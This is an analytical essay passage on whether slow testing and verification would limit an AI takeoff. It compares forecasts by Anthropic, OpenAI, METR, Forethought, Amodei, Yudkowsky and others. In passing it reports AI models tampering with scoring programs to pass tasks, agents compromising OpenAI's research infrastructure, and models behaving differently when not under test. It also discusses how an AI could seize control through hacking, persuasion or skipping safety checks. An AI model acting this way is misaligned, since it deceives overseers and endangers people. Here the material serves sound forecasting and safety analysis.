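They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the effect of better algorithms on AI at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

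Cunningham and colleagues compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's model from early 2025, when the benefit of AI was unclear. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They conclude that the feedback isn't currently strong enough, though they think it is getting stronger.

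The 9% is probably too high as a measure of past feedback. Anthropic expects the true gain to have been somewhat less than fourfold. Producing more code or analysis also speeds up only part of the research, since experiments still need computing power. But the latest few points may have helped much more than the first few, which the average would not show.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times more efficient each year instead of three. If research effort still triples, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. The analysis is useful for tracking the feedback as better data arrive, but it can't yet show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

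*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Interconnects by someone who trains language models, makes a sceptical case that relies less on formulas. The writer thinks that AI research is too messy to automate by trial and error, because good ideas often come from looking through data and following a hunch. He also thinks that companies have too few chips to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of them freely. He based his doubts partly on AI's failure to make discoveries, but OpenAI's mathematical results have since made that argument less convincing. The shortage of chips is still a good reason for doubt, especially for ideas that only a large training run can test.

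### How to tell that a new system is better

A developer also has to measure each new system, and more chips don't always speed up this kind of verification. Measurement is easy for short tasks with clear answers. Suppose two versions of a model each solve about half of a set of problems. Detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points takes about 1,600 problems for each version, according to the formula used for clinical trials, and detecting 1 point takes about 40,000. A company can run these problems at the same time, so the whole test takes hardly longer than a single problem. Giving both versions the same problems usually reduces the number needed.

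But according to Interconnects, AI companies buy training data that look almost identical to popular tests, so a model can score higher on a test without improving much at anything else. Secret tests would help, as they did with protein structures, but people must keep writing new ones that are hard enough.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates models' time horizons, a measure closer to real work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic reports that time horizons have been doubling about every four months, from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR estimated 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview, but this was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

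Making longer tasks is slow because someone has to complete them to measure how long they take. At the recent rate of doubling every four months, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours to 160, roughly a working month, in about 13 months. Timing people on tasks that long would take a month, however many people worked at once, and this wait would also double every four months. METR could ask experts to estimate how long a task takes instead, but the result would be less reliable, and if there are only a few long tasks, one wrong estimate can change the measured time horizon a lot.

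Cheating makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose a model honestly completes 8 of 20 tasks of the same length and passes 4 more by tampering with the scoring program. Its success rate is 60% if the evaluator counts those four and 40% if not, and that choice could determine whether its estimated time horizon is longer or shorter than the tasks. Someone has to notice the tampering and decide how to score it.

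A developer can find out whether its new model is better than its old one by giving both the same long projects and comparing the results. It doesn't need to know how long the projects take people. But the most important projects, such as choosing a direction for a year of research, have no quick and reliable score. A developer could therefore measure improvements in coding almost as fast as it made them, but could take much longer to find out whether a new model had better judgment.

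### How to tell that it is safe

Safety is harder to establish because the developer is looking for rare failures. As with rare side effects in a drug trial, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If each test lasted ten minutes and the developer ran 10,000 at a time, they would take about 50 hours. So even millions of tests can be done quickly, provided each one is short and resembles real use.

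Some failures might appear only after weeks of work, or only when a model detects that it isn't being tested. Better tools for examining what happens inside a model could reduce the need to wait for such failures, but the developer would first have to show that the tools work. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable systems can become harder to monitor and that safety research may not keep up with other AI research.

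Human review can also fall behind, and Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. The company now has Claude check proposed changes as well. In Anthropic's test on past problems, Claude's reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. That is useful, but faster review doesn't protect against the bugs it misses.

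In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it needed for training, and for two weeks it paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training OpenAI analysed, Astra-type models used 59% less computing power, but researchers moved about 85% of that reduction to other models. So a safety check can hold up one model for weeks while most of the company's experiments continue.

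Unlike a drug company, which can't sell a medicine until it has passed its trials, an AI company can use a new model in its own research before safety testing is finished. If it does, a slow safety test won't delay the next model, and the untested model may help build it.

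## What the cases show about takeoff scenarios

A new AI model can start working on its successor the day its training ends, while a new lung drug spends years in trials before doctors can prescribe it. Slow testing could therefore hold up some kinds of takeoff and hardly affect others. The seven cases compare as follows:

| Case | How long one test takes | Do tests run side by side? | Has prediction replaced any? | What people still wait for | Who has to accept the result |
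|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | A tiny fraction of a second for a collision, but years for a suitable eclipse | Collisions do, but colliders came one after another | Yes for relativity; for the Higgs boson it only narrowed the search | Building the instrument | Other physicists |
| DNA and protein structure | About four hours for an urgent genome, weeks to years for a crystal structure | Yes | Yes, for many protein shapes | Growing cells, crystallising difficult proteins | Biologists who use the result |
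| Medicines | Weeks to a year or more of treatment per patient | Patients do, but the phases mostly don't | In a few narrow cases | Recruitment, treatment and follow-up | Regulators, then doctors |
| Automated laboratories | Hours for many reactions, about three weeks for a round of GPT-5's protein experiment | Yes | Partly, as with battery lifetimes | Furnaces, preparing materials, interpreting measurements | The laboratory, and other chemists if it claims a discovery |
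| Mathematics | Seconds to about a week for a computer check | Yes | No need, since the check is a computation | Writing formal proofs, reading what they state | Nobody, if the aim is only to use the theorem |
| Peer review and replication | About 17 weeks for a review, often years for a replication project | Yes | Partly, since bettors foresaw 73% of replication results | Reviewers to start reading, authors to supply missing details | Editors and reviewers |
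| AI research | Under an hour for a small model, about two months for the largest | Small experiments do, but generations of models mostly don't | Partly, since small runs predict some results of large ones | Chips, large training runs, tests of judgment and safety | The developer |

Nearly all of this waiting is at least partly for people or equipment. Physicists wait for builders to finish a collider, authors wait for a reviewer to open their manuscript, and AI researchers wait for chips to become available. More money or machines could shorten all of these waits. The clearest exceptions are growing cells and treating patients. Premise 2, that verification takes time no amount of intelligence can remove, is therefore clearly true of some tests in biology and medicine. For most other tests, nobody knows how short the wait could get.

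Prediction replaced new tests when existing measurements could distinguish between the possible answers, as measurements of Mercury's orbit did for relativity and the archive of known structures did for ordinary proteins. It failed on questions outside the existing data, such as what happens at energies no collider has reached or how patients respond to a drug nobody has taken.

The cases differ most in how long each test takes. A year of treatment in a drug trial lasts about 10,000 times as long as a 50-minute training run, so we can infer almost nothing about how fast AI research can go from the slowness of drug trials.

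### Cheap reasoning and scarce evidence

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a world in which AI does nearly every scientific task that can be done on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. Hypotheses, programs and analyses would be plentiful, but he argues that science would run short of good ways to choose among ideas, access to instruments and materials, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion."

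His example is a search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations narrow these to forty. The laboratory chooses six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room to measure only two. If the agents had proposed a million compositions, the laboratory would still have measured two, though probably better ones.

But evidence can become scarcer relative to ideas even as the total amount of it grows. Suppose AI produced a thousand times as many hypotheses while robots ran ten times as many experiments. Each hypothesis would be a hundred times less likely to be tested, yet scientists would learn from ten times as many experiments. So the growing scarcity of evidence relative to ideas is useful for predicting where queues will form, but not how fast science will move.

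Capable AI should also make choosing and checking easier. A good prediction can often replace a measurement, as AlphaFold's structures do, which weakens DeBardeleben's reply that reasoning can't supply a measurement nobody has made.

His answer is strongest when the remaining theories agree about everything observed so far, because then no one can choose between them just by thinking more. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei describes today's particle physicists as being in this position, with plenty of theories and too little data. He doubts that superintelligence would help them drastically, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

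An AI that keeps thinking without new evidence may also stop making progress. DeBardeleben cites an experiment by Pal and colleagues in which an AI spent up to 2,000 rounds building a network of scientific concepts. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between them. A better system might have kept going for longer, so this is only weak evidence of a general limit. It does suggest that an AI needs a way to notice when running another experiment would be more useful than generating more ideas.

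### Twenty tests in a row

Nobody has estimated how many tests would have to be run one after another during a takeoff. Suppose the number is twenty. If each test took three days, a plausible length for a medium-sized AI experiment, all twenty would take two months. At three weeks each, about the length of a round in GPT-5's protein experiment, they would take about fourteen months. At two years each, an ordinary length for a large clinical trial, they would take forty years.

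| Time per test | 20 tests | 10 tests | Tests that fit into a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days | 60 days | 30 days | 121 |
| Three weeks | About 14 months | About 7 months | 17 |
| Two years | 40 years | 20 years | None |

Halving the number of tests always halves the total time, but whether better reasoning reduces the number of tests needed matters most in the middle row, where each test takes three weeks. If a fast takeoff means one within a year, twenty three-day tests are already fast enough, and even ten two-year tests are too slow. Twenty three-week tests take 60 weeks, so an AI that skipped just three of them would finish within the year, in 51 weeks.

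Most real projects would mix quick and slow tests. Nineteen three-day tests and one two-year test, run in sequence, take about 26 months. Avoiding the slow test would save two years, while skipping nine of the quick ones would save 27 days. An AI would therefore speed up such a project more by avoiding the slowest tests than by reducing the total number.

Failures also lengthen the chain. If each of the twenty steps has a 90% chance of working the first time, there is only a 12% chance that they all do. But on average the AI needs just over two extra tests, which add about a week if each test takes three days and more than four years if each takes two years.

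### What would a takeoff have to test?

An AI could become much more powerful by improving AI software, by inventing new physical technology, or by gaining control over events with technology that already exists. These steps don't have to happen in that order, and they require very different tests.

Improving AI software requires testing whether a new method works in large models, and whether the resulting system is better and safe. Anthropic says that progress in AI rarely comes from a sudden insight, and that developers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Their pace therefore depends on how quickly they can run experiments and how many they can run at once. By this description, testing limits progress, yet Anthropic also expects AI to speed progress up a great deal. Both can be true if most tests are short. Twenty tests run one after another would take 345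 days if five needed a 60-day training run and the other fifteen took three days each, but more than three years if all twenty needed the long run.

New physical technology takes longer because it has to be built. A modern chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, so twenty successive designs, each based on measurements of the previous chip, would take about five years. An AI could avoid some of this delay by simulating its designs, as chip companies already do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, predicts that robots will eventually build factories, power plants and more robots without human labour. The main barriers it identifies are controlling robots well, which is largely a software problem, and making them cheaply, which takes practice at manufacturing them. Better AI software could therefore speed up this automation, but a software intelligence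 explosion wouldn't have to wait for it.

AI may need very little new science to gain power. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares advanced AI to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He argues that even without bodies, they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars. They could also get people to act for them, since people already do many things for someone they have never met.

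Attempts to break into computers can be tested quickly. An attacker can try a break-in on a private copy of a program in minutes, while defenders have to check that a repair doesn't disrupt anything else and then get everyone to install it. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that fixing flaws now holds defenders back more than finding them does. Slow verification could make a takeoff more dangerous in this case, because it delays defenders more than attackers.

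Controlling people and governments is harder to practise. An AI could test a persuasive message on thousands of people in a day, but it can't practise a coup on a copy of a country. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on expertise and finds that people need quick, clear feedback to become experts. Weather forecasters get it every day, while intelligence analysts may never find out whether they were right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, and an AI would face the same shortage of feedback.

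Better thinking does help with predictions over shorter periods. In a later forecasting contest, the best amateurs beat professional analysts who had access to classified data. These amateurs also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other contestants predicted events 100 days ahead, despite having no special knowledge of most of the subjects. An AI that could reliably predict events a few months ahead and revise its plans as it went would not need to predict the next decade.

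*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* concludes that there is no meaningful known minimum time for an AI to reach superhuman ability, and that AI could plausibly become a dominant actor within days or weeks. But the lack of a known minimum is not evidence that the time is short. An AI whose plan relies on voters, soldiers or suppliers also has to wait for them to act.

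An AI that didn't mind hurting people could also skip some of the slowest tests. Amodei lists laws and clinical trial rules among the limits on what AI can do, but he points out that they only constrain an AI that wants to respect them. Drug companies run trials partly to check that a drug is safe. Someone developing a poison wouldn't need to wait for safety results, although they would still need to find out whether it works.

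### Yudkowsky and AI 2027: takeoff in weeks or months

In 2008, Yudkowsky put takeoff at "weeks or less". He defended the idea of rapid improvement in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Chollet, an AI researcher, had argued that an intelligence explosion was impossible, partly because a mind can't improve separately from its environment. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI needs some experience to learn a task, but replies that this doesn't show it needs a lot. His favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human players at the board game Go after playing against itself for three days.

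Go is an unusually favourable case for fast testing. A computer can play a whole game very quickly, and the rules settle who won, so AlphaGo Zero could run millions of perfectly accurate tests entirely on computers. No simulator of the human body is nearly as reliable. AlphaGo Zero's success is therefore evidence that AI could make rapid progress in mathematics and some kinds of programming, but much weaker evidence that it could do so in medicine.

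In the same reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who can use computers but can't run new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that their progress might speed up by a factor of 50. By Amdahl's law, this means that unavoidable waiting took up only about 2% of the original research time. He expects the researchers to keep the waiting short by choosing smaller experiments, which works only if small experiments are good guides to large models. The factor of 50 is a guess to illustrate his point, but if takeoff required ten years of progress at today's speed, it would take about ten weeks at that rate.

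Yudkowsky also suggested that an AI able to design proteins to order might build its own molecular machines and stop depending on the human economy. Programs can now design many proteins, but biologists still have to make them and test what they do. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, he and Soares still treat the need for data as a fairly weak limit, so his view has not changed much.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, treats experiments more explicitly. In the story, AI takes over coding at a fictional company in early 2027 and far surpasses people at everything by about the end of that year. At one point the company runs 300,000 copies of an AI, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person, but together they speed up the search for better algorithms only about fiftyfold because they have too few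 chips for their experiments.

The scenario already includes a large penalty for slow testing, and the question is whether it is large enough. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weight on chips and labour, a fiftyfold gain is possible only if the elasticity of substitution is above about 0.85. One of their two estimates was above that figure and the other was below it.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised mainly their estimate of when takeoff will start. In December 2025 they published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. A later start gives governments more time to prepare, but it doesn't mean takeoff will be slow once it begins.

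### Forethought and Amodei: a century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. In its model, this would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade. Once AI matches human researchers, Forethought expects effort to grow ten-million-fold over the next ten years, even if computing power grows slowly and AI doesn't set off a software intelligence explosion.

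The model at first treats thinking as the only input to research. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* rounds the 600 up to 1,000 and then multiplies it by ten, which still leaves a thousand times more effort than it needs. But the factor of ten is an assumption. If some results depend on a chain of two-year tests, more thinking won't shorten those tests.

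A better reply, from Forethought, is that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not the slowest one. If a fifth of research went fifty times faster and the rest didn't speed up at all, the average speed-up would be almost elevenfold. Over a decade, that would average about a century of progress, but mathematics might advance by 500 years and medicine by only the usual ten. The argument also depends on the fast fields being able to keep going without help from the slow ones, which seems more likely for mathematics than for robotics.

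It also expects scientists to learn far more from each experiment, because it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the data. The savings automated laboratories have already achieved make this plausible, but nobody knows how large the savings would become. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought gave more cautious odds. They thought such an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and 20% likely to compress more than ten.

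In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei similarly predicts that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Of the five scenarios, his covers slow tests in the most detail. He accepts that experiments on cells and animals must wait for biological processes, that some experiments must follow others, and that a large project may therefore have a minimum duration.

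He still expects a tenfold speed-up because he thinks a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. He estimates that researchers make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, and that together these account for over half of all progress. He thinks most of them don't depend on each other, so researchers could work on many at once. Working in parallel doesn't bring the first results any sooner, though, so he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one.

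One of Amodei's examples is CRISPR. Scientists had known since the 1980s that bacteria contain it, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He attributes the delay to a lack of insight. This is partly right, but biologists spent some of those years learning by experiment what CRISPR does, and did not show until 2007 that it protects bacteria from viruses. A smarter biologist could have guessed this in 1990, but would still have had to test it.

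He is probably too optimistic about vaccines when he writes that regulators should arguably have approved the Covid-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. The 42-day wait before anyone in Moderna's main trial could count as a case would have left less than three weeks to make the vaccine, find a safe dose, recruit volunteers and wait for them to fall ill. Approval in two months would have required a different kind of trial or much weaker evidence.

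By 2026 Amodei was more worried about regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and that unless the system changes, AI will overload it. At that rate, a drug designed on the first day of his five-to-ten-year period would not be approved within five years. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting AI predictions of which drugs are toxic, which doses to try, and how patients would have done without treatment. Replacing the placebo group with predictions could roughly halve the number of patients in a trial, but it wouldn't shorten anyone's treatment. Using early biological markers could save more time, as long as they don't mislead doctors as irregular heartbeats did with encainide and flecainide.

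Amodei's forecast also seems to assume that AI stays at roughly the same level for most of the decade. He expects AI to build better AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. In January 2026, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help. If that happened and the returns diminished slowly, biology would have better researchers each year, though the minimum length of a trial would stay the same.

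### Narayanan and Kapoor: slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect change to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from April 2025, they distinguish inventing an AI method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each has its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to work out how to rearrange their buildings and staff.

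On this view, using a technology is itself a long series of tests. Developers of self-driving cars had to put them on real roads to find out what went wrong. They couldn't learn faster by running a million cars at once, because mistakes can kill people. A smarter AI could learn more from each mile and practise in simulation, but somebody would still have to check whether the simulation had left out anything important.

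This argument is convincing for hospitals, roads and power stations, but less so for AI companies, which can adopt their own inventions very quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic had software engineers and automatic tests, and didn't need a regulator's permission. These advantages mean that few other organisations could have moved as fast, but a software intelligence explosion would need only a few like it.

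In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several *AI 2027* authors for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would not be a normal technology if developers soon built and deployed systems that could do essentially everything people can. The two sides still disagree about how likely that is, and about how much a system could learn without years of experience in the world.
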